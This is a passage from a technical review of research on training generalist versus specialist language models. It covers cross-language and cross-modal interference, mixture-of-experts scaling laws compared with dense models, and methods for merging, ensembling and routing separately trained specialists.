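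A specialist can also start from a generalist. Longpre and colleagues took a 2-billion-parameter model already trained on about 400 languages, continued its training on one language, and compared it with a model trained on that language from scratch. The multilingual model was ahead at first, but the model trained from scratch overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. The researchers don't explain why. The comparison also leaves out the compute used to train the multilingual model, which is reasonable for a developer who can download one but not for a developer who must train it. For languages with enough text, then, a long training run from scratch can still produce a better model than one that starts from multilingual training.

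### Skills that depend on simpler skills

Some skills may be practically impossible to learn without learning others. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) built an artificial task, compositional multitask sparse parity, to study this.

The parity of a string of bits (zeros and ones) is 1 if it contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. In a sparse parity task, the network receives a long string, but the answer depends on only a few positions, which the network must learn. In this experiment the string has 64 bits, and four separate groups of four positions each define a simple subtask. Four additional control bits indicate which subtasks are active. If only one control bit is on, the answer is the parity of that group's four bits. The composite task turns on all four control bits, and its answer is the parity of all 16 bits in the four groups.

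Parity is hard to learn because a network that has identified 15 of the 16 positions still can't predict the answer better than chance. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64, but only about 635,000 ways to choose four. A network that already knows the parities of the four groups can solve the composite task by combining four numbers.

Michaud and colleagues trained small networks with two hidden layers either on a composite task alone or on an equal mixture of that task and its four simple subtasks. Of the 40 networks trained on the mixture, 27 learned the composite task within two billion samples, and most of those needed fewer than 200 million. None of the 40 trained on the composite task alone learned it within that limit. The mixture worked better even though only a fifth of each batch came from the composite task.

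The probable explanation is that the first layer learns the parity of each group and the second layer combines them. But this can't be the whole explanation, because networks with a single hidden layer have no earlier layer to build on and still did better with the mixture than with the composite task alone. These networks were slower, and 19 of 40 succeeded.

The result is a strong case of transfer and evidence against the idea that a specialist needs only data from its own domain. Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and say it is unclear whether real tasks show similarly strong effects. They point out that self-driving cars don't need to train on a broad collection of text. The experiment is also better evidence for broad training data than for broad models. A developer who knew which simpler skills a task required could include them in a specialist's training and leave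 out everything else. Identifying those skills is difficult, though, and a generalist's developer doesn't need to do it.

### Text, images and sound

Text, images and sound differ more than two languages do, so mixing them is a harder test of shared training. In *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026) trained 268 mixture-of-experts models with 457 million to 8.3 billion total parameters on different combinations of text, images and sound. They fitted a scaling law that includes two kinds of interference.

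In the first kind, one type of data makes another less useful for training. When a fraction *h* of the tokens comes from another type, the model learns a given type as if the amount of that data had been multiplied by e^(*vh*), where a negative *v* means interference. The fitted *v* was −0.56 for the effect of images on text, −0.58 for text on images, and −0.80 for images on audio. Text had only a small effect on audio (−0.10), and audio had no reliable effect on text or images. If a developer adds 100 billion image tokens to a trillion text tokens, images make up one eleventh of the mixture, and the model learns text as if it had about 5%, or 50 billion, fewer text tokens.

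In the second kind, the data types compete for the model's parameters. When a type makes up 10% of the training tokens, the model's effective size for that type is 66% of its real size if the type is text, 47% if it is images and 19% if it is audio. Khandelwal and colleagues found that their models' experts had not specialized by data type, which may be why the competition was so strong. They also used the formula to predict the losses of three further training runs, including one of a 12.6-billion-parameter model, and eight of the nine predictions were within 2.6% of the measured value.

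The average for images combines two opposite effects. When the researchers fitted image tasks separately, text helped the model understand images (*v* = +0.40) but hurt its ability to generate them (−0.72). Whether text and images interfere therefore depends partly on the image task.

A more tightly controlled experiment on image understanding found no harm to text. *More Than Seeing* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained pairs of models with 71 million to 3 billion active parameters. Both models in a pair read the same text in the same order, but one saw the images while the other saw blank placeholders. Their losses on plain text never differed by more than about 0.13%. On text that accompanied images, the model that saw the images had the lower loss, and its advantage grew from about 3% at the smallest compute budget to 8% at the largest. However, these models never had to generate images.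 Both also used the same number of tokens for image positions, so the experiment doesn't measure what a developer gives up by spending compute on images instead of text.

Separate weights may also prevent some of the interference. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models that both understand and generate images. A model trained on 520 billion tokens of text and 520 billion of video predicted text slightly better than one trained on the same text alone, though it trained on twice as many tokens in total. Adding images with captions made text prediction worse, and the researchers suspect that the captions, which differ from ordinary prose, contributed more to this than the images did.

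Their standard model was already partly divided, with separate feed-forward layers (the parts of the network that process each token individually) for text and images. In a direct test, replacing shared feed-forward layers with separate ones lowered text perplexity from 15.93 to 15.13 and improved image generation. The separate version does the same amount of computation per token but stores 2.3 billion parameters instead of 1.5 billion, so some of the gain may come from its greater capacity.

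Tong and colleagues also tested whether a specialist does better with more data from its own domain. They trained one model on 100 billion tokens of questions about images, and others on 20 billion tokens of such questions plus 80 billion of plain text, video or captioned images. All the mixed models answered more accurately than the specialist, despite being trained on only a fifth as many questions. The same pattern held when models predicted what a moving robot would see next. On these tasks, the specialist did worse because its data was too narrow, and a larger specialist would have the same disadvantage.

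### How far size reduces interference

In the language experiments, the fitted exponents imply that a tenfold increase in parameters cuts the loss caused by competition for capacity to about a third. In the experiments with text, images and sound, the same increase cuts it to about a third for images and a little under half for text and audio. At these rates interference never reaches zero, but it eventually becomes a smaller drawback than the memory and data that separate models would need.

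Increasing model size does less to reduce the other kind of interference that Khandelwal and colleagues measured, in which images make text less useful for training. Their formula gives this effect the same strength in small and large models, and only more data reduces the resulting loss. This is partly an assumption, because they fitted one set of coefficients to all sizes and would not have detected a coefficient that shrank in much larger models. The measured language scores improve with size, which suggests that fixed coefficients may be too pessimistic. Interference is most likely to persist for tasks that are very rare, for languages with little text and few relatives, and for image generation in a network that shares all its weights.

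These experiments also provide little evidence about which design a developer with a large budget should choose. None of their models uses more than about 8 billion parameters per token. Most baselines are single models trained on one language or one type of data, and no study compares a generalist with a full set of specialists and a router that together use the same total memory. Most measurements are of loss, which may not show whether a model can combine two skills in one answer. The training mixtures also consist of broad categories such as languages and images, while many tasks people give a model, such as checking a contract or correcting a program, are in text and draw on many of the same skills. Interference among those tasks could be much weaker than between images and audio, but pretraining experiments have not yet measured it.

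## Scaling-law measurements of mixture-of-experts against dense models

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model gains capacity without more computation per token. Since interference shrinks as capacity grows, the extra capacity might give one network much of the benefit of separate specialists. Researchers have fitted scaling laws to several thousand small and medium-sized models to measure how much it helps. At equal training compute, all but the smallest MoEs usually reach a lower loss than dense models. At equal memory, the advantage is smaller and sometimes disappears.

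### How an expert layer works

A layer of a language model has two main parts. Attention combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token individually. An MoE layer replaces the feed-forward network with a router and a set of experts, each of which is a feed-forward network.

Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, give the standard equations. A token reaches the layer as a list of numbers, *x*. The router multiplies this list by a matrix of learned weights, *W*, to get one score for each expert:

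*s* = *x*ᵀ*W*

The layer keeps only the *k* experts with the highest scores and converts those scores into weights that add up to 1:

*g*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ), with the sum over the *k* chosen experts

The other experts get a weight of zero and don't run. The output is the weighted sum of what the chosen experts produce:

*y* = Σ *g*ᵢ FFNᵢ(*x*)

If a layer has four experts with scores of 2, 1, 0.5 and −1, and *k* is 2, the first two experts run, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Each layer has its own router, which selects experts separately for each token, so the tokens in one sentence can pass through many combinations of experts. Some designs add shared experts, which run on every token and are meant to hold knowledge that all inputs need.

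Developers add a load-balancing penalty to the training loss to stop the router from leaving most experts idle. *Slicing and Dicing* gives a common form, *E* × Σ *f*ᵢ*P*ᵢ, where *E* is the number of experts, *f*ᵢ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert *i*, and *P*ᵢ is the average probability the router assigns to it. With four experts and one active per token, the penalty is 1 when the load is even and close to 4 when one expert gets every token. A penalty that is too strong can hurt the model's performance on its main task. Another method avoids the penalty by slightly raising the scores of underused experts after each training step and lowering those of overused ones.

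### A sevenfold advantage in compute

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, measure the advantage of an MoE by its efficiency leverage, *EL*. This is the compute a dense model needs to reach a given loss, divided by the compute the MoE needs to reach the same loss:

*EL* = *C*(dense) / *C*(MoE)

A leverage of 2 means that the MoE needs half as much compute. Tian and colleagues trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters and fitted the law

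*EL* = *Â*^(*a* + *d* log *C* + *β* log *G* + *γ*(log *G*)²)

Here *C* is the training compute and *G* is the granularity, which is twice the model's width divided by one expert's width, so a higher *G* means smaller experts. The activation ratio, *A*, is the share of experts that run on each token. With the fitted values, *Â* is roughly *A* + 0.016. The other coefficients are *a* = 1.23, *d* = −0.0761, *β* = −0.117 and *γ* = 0.0167. The formula reproduces the paper's predictions with base-10 logarithms for compute and base-2 logarithms for granularity.

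For a budget of 10²² operations, an activation ratio of 3.1% and a granularity of 12, the exponent is

1.23 − 1.674 − 0.419 + 0.215 ≈ −0.65

*Â* is 0.047, and 0.047 to the power −0.65 is about 7.2, so a dense model would need about seven times as much compute to reach the same loss. The law also implies that the leverage at this budget would stay below 15 even with an unlimited number of experts, because *Â* can't fall below 0.016.

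To test the prediction, Tian and colleagues trained an MoE called Ling-mini-beta and a dense model on the same trillion tokens. The table combines their results with the usual estimates of compute and memory, at two bytes per parameter.

| | Dense model | Ling-mini-beta |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 6.1 billion | 0.85 billion |
| Total parameters | 6.1 billion | 17.5 billion |
| Training operations | 3.7 × 10²² | 5.1 × 10²¹ |
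| Operations per token in use | 12.2 billion | 1.7 billion |
| Memory for the weights | 12 GB | 35 GB |
| Average score on 34 benchmarks | 44.0 | 45.5 |

The MoE matched the dense model's final training loss to within about 0.01, using a seventh of the compute and nearly three times the memory. Each token uses about 3.4% of the MoE's experts but 4.9% of its parameters, because attention runs on every token. The MoE scored much lower than the dense model on one test, BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning problems (35.7 against 48.0).

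### Whether the advantage grows with compute

In Tian and colleagues' scaling law, the leverage of this design grows by a factor of about 1.26 with every tenfold increase in compute, from 4.5 at 10²⁰ operations to 7.2 at 10²². It would reach 14.5 at 10²⁵ if the trend continued.

Such growth is possible only if MoEs and dense models improve at different rates. Suppose that a dense model's loss is *bC*^(−*p*) and an MoE's is *b*′*C*^(−*q*). Setting the two losses equal gives

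*EL* = (*b*/*b*′)^(1/*p*) × *C*^(*q*/*p* − 1)

If the exponents *p* and *q* are equal, the leverage is the same at every compute budget. Growth by a factor of 1.26 per tenfold increase in compute implies that *q* is about 10% larger than *p*. Ludziejewski and colleagues fitted their law to more than 280 models. Their law also lets the exponents vary with the number of experts, and it predicts savings that grow with the budget.

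Zoubeirou a Mayaki (2026), in *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, reaches a different result from statistical theory. The paper proves that, after training on *n* examples, an MoE's expected squared error is at most on the order of

*N*ₐ^(−2*s*/*m*) + *N*ₐ/*n* + *Tk* log(*eE*/*k*)/*n*

In this formula, *s* is the smoothness of the function to be learned, *m* is the number of dimensions in which the data really vary, *T* is the number of layers times the length of the text, and *e* is 2.718. The first two terms are the same as for a dense network with *N*ₐ parameters, so the exponents are the same. The total number of experts, *E*, appears only in the last term, where a larger *E* slightly raises the bound because the router has more combinations to choose from.

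This is weak evidence against a growing advantage, because real MoEs may do better than an upper bound on the error. Zoubeirou a Mayaki calls the bound conservative and found experimentally that large pools of experts beat it. With four active experts, enlarging the pool from 16 to 64 lowered the loss from 2.73 to 2.37, even though the bound's last term grew. The loss rose with that term, as the theory suggests, only in pools with up to eight experts per active expert.

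In 2022, Clark and colleagues concluded that MoEs lose their advantage over dense models beyond a certain size, but they trained all their models on the same amount of data. Tian and colleagues argue that this left the MoEs undertrained, because the best MoE for a given compute budget has fewer active parameters and trains on more text than the best dense model. Under the scaling law of Ludziejewski and colleagues, the best dense model for 10²² operations has 18.8 billion parameters and trains on 89 billion tokens, while the best MoE with 32 experts has 12.2 billion active parameters and trains on 137 billion tokens.

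The measurements therefore suggest that the leverage grows with compute, but they cover a limited range. Tian and colleagues fitted their law to runs of at most 3 × 10²⁰ operations and checked it at a larger scale with only one pair of models. If the leverage stopped growing at 10²² operations, it would be half the predicted value at 10²⁵, but mixture-of-experts models would still save a large amount of compute.

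### The size of experts and the value of sharing

Other scaling laws include design details such as expert size. Tian and colleagues found the lowest loss at a granularity of around 12 for every budget they tested, though uneven routing moved the optimum towards larger experts. In *Slicing and Dicing*, the best experts were a quarter to a half as wide as a dense model's feed-forward network in models with 50 million active parameters, and an eighth as wide or less in models with 300 million. Both works found that several small active experts do better than one large one.

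The studies disagree about shared experts. Tian and colleagues recommend including one, and Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts*, call them essential. Zhao, Fu and colleagues fitted a scaling law to 446 runs, covering total parameters, active parameters, training tokens, the number of active experts and the proportion of active experts that are shared. The best proportion was between 13% and 31%. But in *Slicing and Dicing*, adding a shared expert gave equal or worse results in every configuration. In both that paper and Tian and colleagues' study, whether to include a shared expert mattered much less than the number and size of the experts. One possible reason is that attention already provides a large shared part of the model.

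### Equal memory and equal size

The best sparsity for an MoE, meaning how small a share of it runs on each token, depends on what the comparison holds fixed. If only compute is fixed, the MoE should be as sparse as possible. Tian and colleagues' best models had an activation ratio of 0.8%, the lowest they tried. In *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026) trained MoEs with up to 79 billion total parameters. They also found that predicted loss kept falling up to the sparsest models in their range, which use 1.5% of their parameters on each token.

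Sarkar and colleagues then fixed the hardware and time instead, at four servers for five days. Very sparse models complete fewer useful operations in that time because they spend more of it moving data between processors. The best design was now less sparse, with a predicted loss 0.031 lower than the sparsest model's. They also trained models with up to 250 billion total parameters, and the ranking reversed when they compared models by hardware time instead of operations.

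Memory limits move the optimum further towards dense models. *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) explains why by counting parameters. In a layer whose experts are as wide as the model, attention has 4 units of parameters and each expert has 3. With eight experts and one active, 7 of 28 units run on each token, or 25%. With 64 experts and eight active, the fraction of active experts is the same, but only 28 of 196 units run, or 14%. If the total number of parameters has to stay the same, the model with more experts must therefore be narrower or shallower, and it does less computation on each token. The paper found that this lowers performance.

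For the same reason, a larger training budget can favour a dense model when memory is fixed, even though it favours MoEs when memory is not limited. The scaling law of Ludziejewski and colleagues puts the best number of experts for an 80 GB card at 32 or more for 10²¹ operations, 16 for 10²², eight for 10²³ and one, meaning a dense model, for 10²⁴. At 10²¹ operations, the best dense model leaves most of the card's memory unused, so there is room for more experts. At 10²⁴, there is enough compute to train a dense model that fills the card.

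Li and colleagues made the strictest comparison, holding total parameters and compute equal. They trained nearly 200 models of about 2 billion parameters and more than 50 of about 7 billion. At the smaller size, MoEs beat the dense model when between 15% and 48% of their parameters were active, and did best at 20%. The best MoE came close to a dense model trained with almost twice the compute. Because it used less compute per token, it needed 4.6 times as many training tokens as the dense model with equal compute. When both have the same amount of unique text, the MoE keeps its lead only by training on that text repeatedly.

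Zhao and colleagues fixed total parameters and tokens but let compute vary. Under their scaling law, the optimal share of active parameters falls from 43% for a model with 20 billion parameters to 20% for one with a trillion. After taking compute into account, they recommend 5% to 9%. These figures are consistent with the finding that sparser models do better at equal compute, because denser models get more compute in their comparison.

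In *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization*, Wan, Han and colleagues (2026) found across more than 670 models that the range of nearly optimal designs widens as budgets grow. A developer of a large MoE could therefore save memory by choosing a smaller total size, with little loss of quality.

### Recall and reasoning

A lower loss doesn't improve all abilities equally. *Mixture of Parrots* (2024) compared MoEs with dense models of the same total size. The MoEs did as well on tasks that mainly require memory but worse on reasoning.

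Nakamura and colleagues trained MoEs with 8 to 256 experts per layer on 125 billion tokens. Adding experts kept lowering the pretraining loss and improving scores on TriviaQA, which tests factual knowledge, and HellaSwag, which tests common sense. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose at first and then fell. They found a similar pattern on programming tests when they trained other models mainly on Python code. Sparser models programmed better when few parameters were active, but denser models did better when many were.

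Nakamura and colleagues give two explanations for the decline in reasoning. One is that each expert gets too little training data. Reasoning was best at about 20 training tokens per total parameter, or about 6 billion parameters for a model trained on 125 billion tokens. The other is that reasoning needs more computation on each token. Among models with the same ratio of tokens to parameters, those that activated more experts at a time reasoned better. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and taking the most common of 128 answers both raised scores, but the sparsest models still did worse than somewhat denser ones.

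If these explanations are right, enough data and enough active parameters should solve the problem. Other results partly support this. Ling-mini-beta, trained on 57 tokens per total parameter, beat its dense counterpart on average in both mathematics (34.7 against 32.9) and programming (39.8 against 36.9), despite its poor result on BBH. Li and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter MoE, with 20% of its parameters active, scored 15.5 on GSM8K, against 13.3 for a dense model trained with nearly twice the compute. Their sparser MoEs fell behind the dense model and still trailed it in mathematics after fine-tuning.

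This suggests that, in a system with many tasks, factual knowledge about separate subjects is easier to spread over experts than reasoning, which many subjects need. A very sparse generalist model could store a great deal of knowledge about law, medicine and engineering but still make more mistakes than a denser model on multi-step problems.

### Adding experts as languages are added

Most of these laws treat the training data as one mixture, so they can't show whether experts help more as the number of tasks grows. In *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this using languages as the tasks. They trained 64 configurations with 93 to 590 million active parameters, 1 to 32 experts, and 1, 12, 50 or 200 languages.

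They then measured how much the loss on 12 languages rose when the model also had to learn 188 others. The number of training tokens in each of the 12 stayed the same, so the models with more languages trained for longer. The loss rose by 0.080 in dense models, 0.065 with four experts, 0.032 with 16 and 0.014 with 32, so using 32 experts removed 83% of the increase seen in dense models. Three repetitions at one model size, each from a different random start, gave reductions of 84%, 83% and 66%.

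Experts therefore lower the loss and also reduce how much each additional language raises it. Scores on ability tests were less consistent. Experts helped more with 200 languages than with 12 on a grammar test, but less on two common-sense tests.

Many individual languages also recovered more slowly than the average. When Dag and colleagues expanded a model with 32 experts from 50 languages to 200, it took 1.92 times the compute to bring the average loss on the original 50 back to its old level. At that point, 32 of the 50 were still worse off. Restoring all of them took up to 2.32 times the compute. With a separate specialist for each language, adding the other 150 would have left the original 50 unchanged.

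### Whether these results are evidence for modularity

An MoE with 32 experts has more parameters than a dense model and divides them into parts. Dag and colleagues found that increasing the number of active parameters also reduced how much adding languages hurt performance, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from capacity. *Slicing and Dicing* tested the effect of division alone by splitting a dense model's feed-forward network into two, four or eight smaller ones without adding parameters. All the parts ran on every token, either with equal weights or with weights that a router-like component learned. At every model size, performance got worse as the number of parts increased.

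That experiment doesn't test choosing different parts for different inputs, which is what makes it practical to store so many parameters, but it is evidence against the idea that dividing a network helps in itself. There is also little evidence that experts divide the work in a way people would recognise. Li and colleagues suspect that specialisation contributes to the optimum at 20%, but note that researchers have not clearly observed it even in the best MoEs. Dag and colleagues cite a more encouraging finding that routing in multilingual MoEs depends on the language in the early and late layers but is largely shared between languages in the middle ones.

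Because developers train and release these MoEs as single units, the scaling laws support a monolithic model with selective computation more than a modular system. The laws don't show whether a subset of the experts could work alone, and none of them covers separately trained experts or measures how hard it is to replace one.

The results also weaken part of the case for separate specialists. An MoE saves computation on each input and, in the language experiments, avoids much of the interference, while its tasks still share attention layers and benefit from one another's data. A system of specialists that beats a dense generalist may therefore do no better than an MoE of the same total size. To show that separate training is better, researchers would have to compare the specialists with an MoE that has the same total parameters, active parameters and training data.

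## Experiments that merge, average or route between separately trained models

A developer can train specialist models separately and combine them afterwards, instead of training one network on every task. In the experiments so far, choosing between specialists for each input has usually worked better than averaging their weights once for all inputs. Some systems built from separately trained parts beat jointly trained ones at equal compute, though by small margins. Joint training does better when it gets all the data and more compute.

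### Three ways to combine specialists

Suppose a developer has several specialists fine-tuned from the same base model and gives specialist *i* a share *a*ᵢ, with the shares adding up to 1. Lotfi, Caccia and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs in Ensembling, Merging and Routing Among Parameter-Efficient Experts*, compare three ways of using them. An ensemble runs every specialist and averages the probabilities they assign to the next token:

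*p* = Σ *a*ᵢ*p*ᵢ

Merging averages the specialists' weights, *w*, into one model before anyone uses it:

*w* = Σ *a*ᵢ*w*ᵢ

Routing, as they define it, also averages weights, but the shares depend on the input *x*:

*w*(*x*) = Σ *a*ᵢ(*x*)*w*ᵢ

If one specialist gets a share of 1 and the others get 0, routing simply picks a specialist.

For example, a legal specialist might give the correct next word in a contract a probability of 0.8, and a medical specialist might give it 0.2. Their losses are 0.22 and 1.61. An ensemble with equal shares gives the word a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69, which is higher than the legal specialist's loss but lower than the two models' average of 0.92. An ensemble's loss is never higher than the average of its members' losses, weighted by their shares. Merging has no such guarantee, because a network's output is not a sum of its weights, and a model halfway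 between two good models could be useless.

### Why averaging weights can work

Two networks that start from different random weights may store the same feature in different neurons, so averaging their weights mixes unrelated features. Specialist models fine-tuned from the same base start with identical weights and usually change them only slightly, so their neurons still correspond.

Lotfi and colleagues moved in a straight line from one specialist's weights to another's and measured the loss on a mixture of both tasks. The loss did not rise along the way, so the averaged models still worked. But for several pairs of tasks, using the right specialist for each input gave a lower loss than any point on the line.

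Merging methods often use task vectors, which list the change that fine-tuning made to each weight. A task vector is *v*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ − *w*₀, where *w*ᵢ is the fine-tuned model and *w*₀ is the base model. Task arithmetic adds up the task vectors, scales the sum and adds it to the base. *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that multiplies the average task vector by 0.8. Multiplying by 1 instead gives the plain average of the fine-tuned models.

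If two specialists change a weight in opposite directions, their changes partly cancel out. TIES, a 2023 method, is designed to prevent this in three steps. First, it trims each task vector by setting small changes to zero. Then, for each weight, it adds up the remaining changes and checks whether the total is positive or negative. Finally, it averages only the changes with the same sign as the total. In the example below, TIES trims any change smaller than 0.10.

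| | First weight | Second weight | Third weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the mathematics specialist | +0.60 | +0.02 | +0.30 |
| Change in the law specialist | −0.20 | −0.40 | +0.50 |
| Plain average | +0.20 | −0.19 | +0.40 |
| Task arithmetic with a scale of 0.8 | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.32 |
| TIES | +0.60 | −0.40 | +0.40 |

The specialists' changes to the first weight have opposite signs and add up to +0.40, so TIES keeps the whole mathematics change and discards the law change. For the second weight, it trims the tiny mathematics change and keeps the whole law change, which plain averaging would cut by about half. TIES therefore keeps useful changes at full strength, but when the specialists need opposite changes to the same weight, it discards one of them.

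### Adding specialists or enlarging the base

Wang and colleagues measured how merging scales with 10,866 merged models. For base models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, they trained nine specialists each, covering five fields of mathematics, three sciences and programming. They merged different subsets of the nine and fitted the average loss as

*L* = *L*\* + *BN*^(−*β*) + *AN*^(−*γ*)/(*k* + *b*)

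Here *N* is the size of the base and *k* is the number of merged specialists. The first two terms form a floor that only a larger base can lower. The last term shrinks roughly as 1/*k*.

The 1/*k* comes from averaging. Each task vector is the average of all task vectors plus a deviation. Averaging *k* vectors partly cancels the deviations, reducing their variance to 1/*k* of its original size. Close to the base model, the loss is roughly quadratic in the weights, so the extra loss from these deviations is proportional to their variance. As *k* grows, the merged model approaches the average of all the specialists, so the floor is that averaged model's loss rather than the loss of a model with every specialist's full skill.

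The fitted constants for biology show how much each choice affects the loss. With plain averaging, *L*\* is 0.639, *B* is 0.620, *β* is 0.372, *A* is 0.159 and *b* is 0.023, with *N* in billions, and *γ* is almost zero. These constants give the following losses on biology text.

| Specialists merged | Base of 7 billion | Base of 14 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.095 | 1.026 |
| 2 | 1.018 | 0.949 |
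| 3 | 0.992 | 0.923 |
| 9 | 0.957 | 0.888 |
| Unlimited | 0.939 | 0.871 |

Adding a second specialist to the smaller base lowered the loss by 0.077, slightly more than the 0.068 gained by doubling the size of the base. The third specialist lowered it by only 0.026 and the ninth by 0.002. Three specialists on the larger base had a lower loss than any number of specialists on the smaller one. Across all nine domains, going from one specialist to nine on the smallest base lowered the average loss from 0.816 to 0.739, while a single specialist on a base of 32 billion parameters had a loss of 0.493.

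For a developer who already has the specialists, merging in more of them still takes less memory and compute than doubling the size of the base model, which doubles the memory and the compute per token. Merging changes neither. Merging nine models of 72 billion parameters took less than one GPU-hour, although training them took far more. The merging method mattered little at scale. With eight specialists on the 32-billion-parameter base, all four methods tested had losses within about 2% of each other.

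The law probably overstates the benefit of merging for a system that has to serve many tasks, because its starting point, *k* = 1, is the average result of a randomly chosen specialist, which is usually the wrong one for the test. Wang and colleagues also merged five specialists built on Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on ordinary benchmarks. On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, the average specialist scored 0.369, the merged model 0.679 and the best specialist 0.835. On an instruction-following test, the best specialist scored 0.545, but the merged model scored 0.251, no better than the average specialist. The merged model also refused harmful requests less often than the safety specialist did.

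The gains may also shrink more slowly when the specialists are more varied. In a test with 16 specialists, including ones for Japanese, Korean and medicine, the average loss fell by 0.044 between two and four specialists and by another 0.089 between four and 16. A pure 1/*k* law would predict a second drop of only 0.033. Wang and colleagues say these results follow the same law, but the fit requires a much larger *b* than most of their other fits.

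### Merging, ensembling and routing on the same tasks

Lotfi and colleagues compared all three methods using a public collection of 256 LoRA adapters for Phi-2, a 2.8-billion-parameter model. Each adapter was trained on one language task. The collection's creators had also grouped the tasks into ten clusters by how similar the adapters' weights were, and trained a new adapter for each cluster. Lotfi and colleagues combined these ten adapters in several ways and tested each combination on all 256 tasks, without information about which task an input came from.

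The table lists the main methods from lowest to highest loss. The operation counts are based on the usual estimate of two operations per parameter per token and exclude the small number added by the adapters and the router.

| Method | Model runs per token | Operations per token | Adapters stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing with learned shares | 1 | 5.6 billion | 10, plus a router |
| Ensemble with learned shares | 10 | 56 billion | 10 |
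| Learned ensemble distilled into one model | 1 | 5.6 billion | 1 |
| Ensemble with equal shares | 10 | 56 billion | 10 |
| Merging with learned shares | 1 | 5.6 billion | 1 |
| Merging with equal shares | 1 | 5.6 billion | 1 |
| One adapter trained on all tasks | 1 | 5.6 billion | 1 |

The equally weighted ensemble had a loss of 0.990. Routing had a lower loss with about a tenth of the inference compute, and did only slightly worse than an oracle that is always given the task and uses the adapter for its cluster. However, a learned router needs training data from all the tasks and can have more parameters than the adapters themselves.

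Fixed shares are a poor way to protect individual tasks. When the researchers chose the ensemble's shares to minimize the loss on the worst-off task, the average loss rose to 1.150. A router can serve a difficult task without changing how it handles the others.

Merging the ten adapters with equal shares produces one adapter of the same size as the single adapter trained on everything, yet the merged adapter did better. The single adapter therefore seems to have done poorly because it trained badly, as Khan's shared adapter did, and not because it had a tenth of the ten adapters' combined weights. *Exploring the Benefits of Training Expert Language Models over Instruction Tuning* (2023) reports a similar result. A model trained on one task beat a model trained on more than 300 by an average of 3.20% on 11 datasets that neither had seen. Joint fine-tuning was the weaker method in both cases,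 but neither result concerns joint pretraining.

Specialist adapters can also be too narrow. Of the 256 single-task adapters, 58 were not the best adapter for their own task. An oracle choosing among the ten cluster adapters had a lower loss than one choosing among all 256. Related tasks helped each other enough that training on them together was better than training on each alone.

### A gate over frozen specialists

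A harder test for specialists is to compare them with a jointly trained model that has the same total number of parameters. In *A Theoretical Framework for Modular Learning of Robust Generative Models*, Cortes, Mohri and Zhong (2026) trained three small models separately on Wikipedia, program code and educational web pages. They then froze the models and trained a gate, a small network that sets how much each model contributes for a given text. The whole system had about 20 million parameters, including about 290,000 in the gate.

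The gated system reached a loss of 4.994 on a mixture of the three kinds of text. A dense model of the same total size, trained on all the data, reached 5.133, and a jointly trained MoE of similar size reached 5.080. In a larger test, a system of three specialists, each with about 1.6 billion parameters, reached 4.734, compared with 4.829 for a dense model with 4.9 billion parameters. Cortes and colleagues warn that a modular model is not guaranteed to beat one retrained on all the data.

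Several features of the test favour the gated system. Its gate reads the whole text before setting the shares, so it has already seen the tokens that the specialists must predict. A constraint on the total probability limits this advantage, but because the gate reads the whole text first, the system can't write text one token at a time in the usual way. A second router that sees only the preceding tokens did almost as well as the gate, but the researchers tested it only on artificial number sequences. The gated system also runs all three specialists on every text, whereas an MoE can skip some of its experts.

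The models also seem to have had very little training. In the small test, the three specialists trained on about 31 million tokens in total, roughly 1.5 per parameter. Nakamura and colleagues found that MoEs did best on reasoning at about 20 tokens per parameter. In the larger test, the dense model was almost 250 times the size of the one in the small test, but its loss was only 0.3 lower, which suggests it was also far from fully trained. More data might help the jointly trained models catch up.

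Cortes and colleagues attribute the gated model's advantage to differences between the domains, measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence. They prove that a single model's average loss on the separate domains must exceed the ideal by at least this divergence. But the result holds for any model that assigns probabilities to texts, including the gated one, so it does not explain why the gated model does better. The divergence is also too small to account for the gap of 0.139 per token measured in the small test. With three domains, it is at most ln 3, or about 1.1 per text, which is 0.009 per token for texts of 128 tokens. Most of the gap must come from something else, such as easier training or the gate's access to the whole text.

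### Joining specialists into a mixture-of-experts model

Developers can also turn separately trained specialists into the experts of one MoE, which avoids running every specialist in full. In *Branch-Train-MiX*, Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) did this in three stages. First, they trained three copies of Llama 2 7B separately, one each on mathematics, code and Wikipedia. They then used the copies' feed-forward networks as experts, added the original model's as a fourth, and averaged all other weights, including attention. Finally, they added a router that picks two experts per token and trained the whole model on all the data for another 80 billion tokens.

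Separate training made the specialists strong in their own domains but worse at other tasks. The mathematics specialist's score on GSM8K rose from 14.7 to 39.5, but its score on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, fell from 58.5 to 37.1. The joined model kept most of the gains and lost little general knowledge. It averaged 47.9 across all the tests, compared with 40.7 for the original Llama and 43.4 for an ensemble that combined, for each input, the two specialists whose training data matched it best.

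A dense model trained further on the same data scored 44.5, but it had fewer parameters. The more informative comparison is with an MoE that started from four identical copies of Llama's feed-forward networks and trained jointly throughout. It scored 46.3 with the same data and 47.3 with slightly more compute than Branch-Train-MiX used, which left separate training only 0.6 points ahead. Separate training was more efficient because the specialists didn't have to exchange data constantly, so Sukhbaatar and colleagues could process more than twice as many tokens with similar compute.

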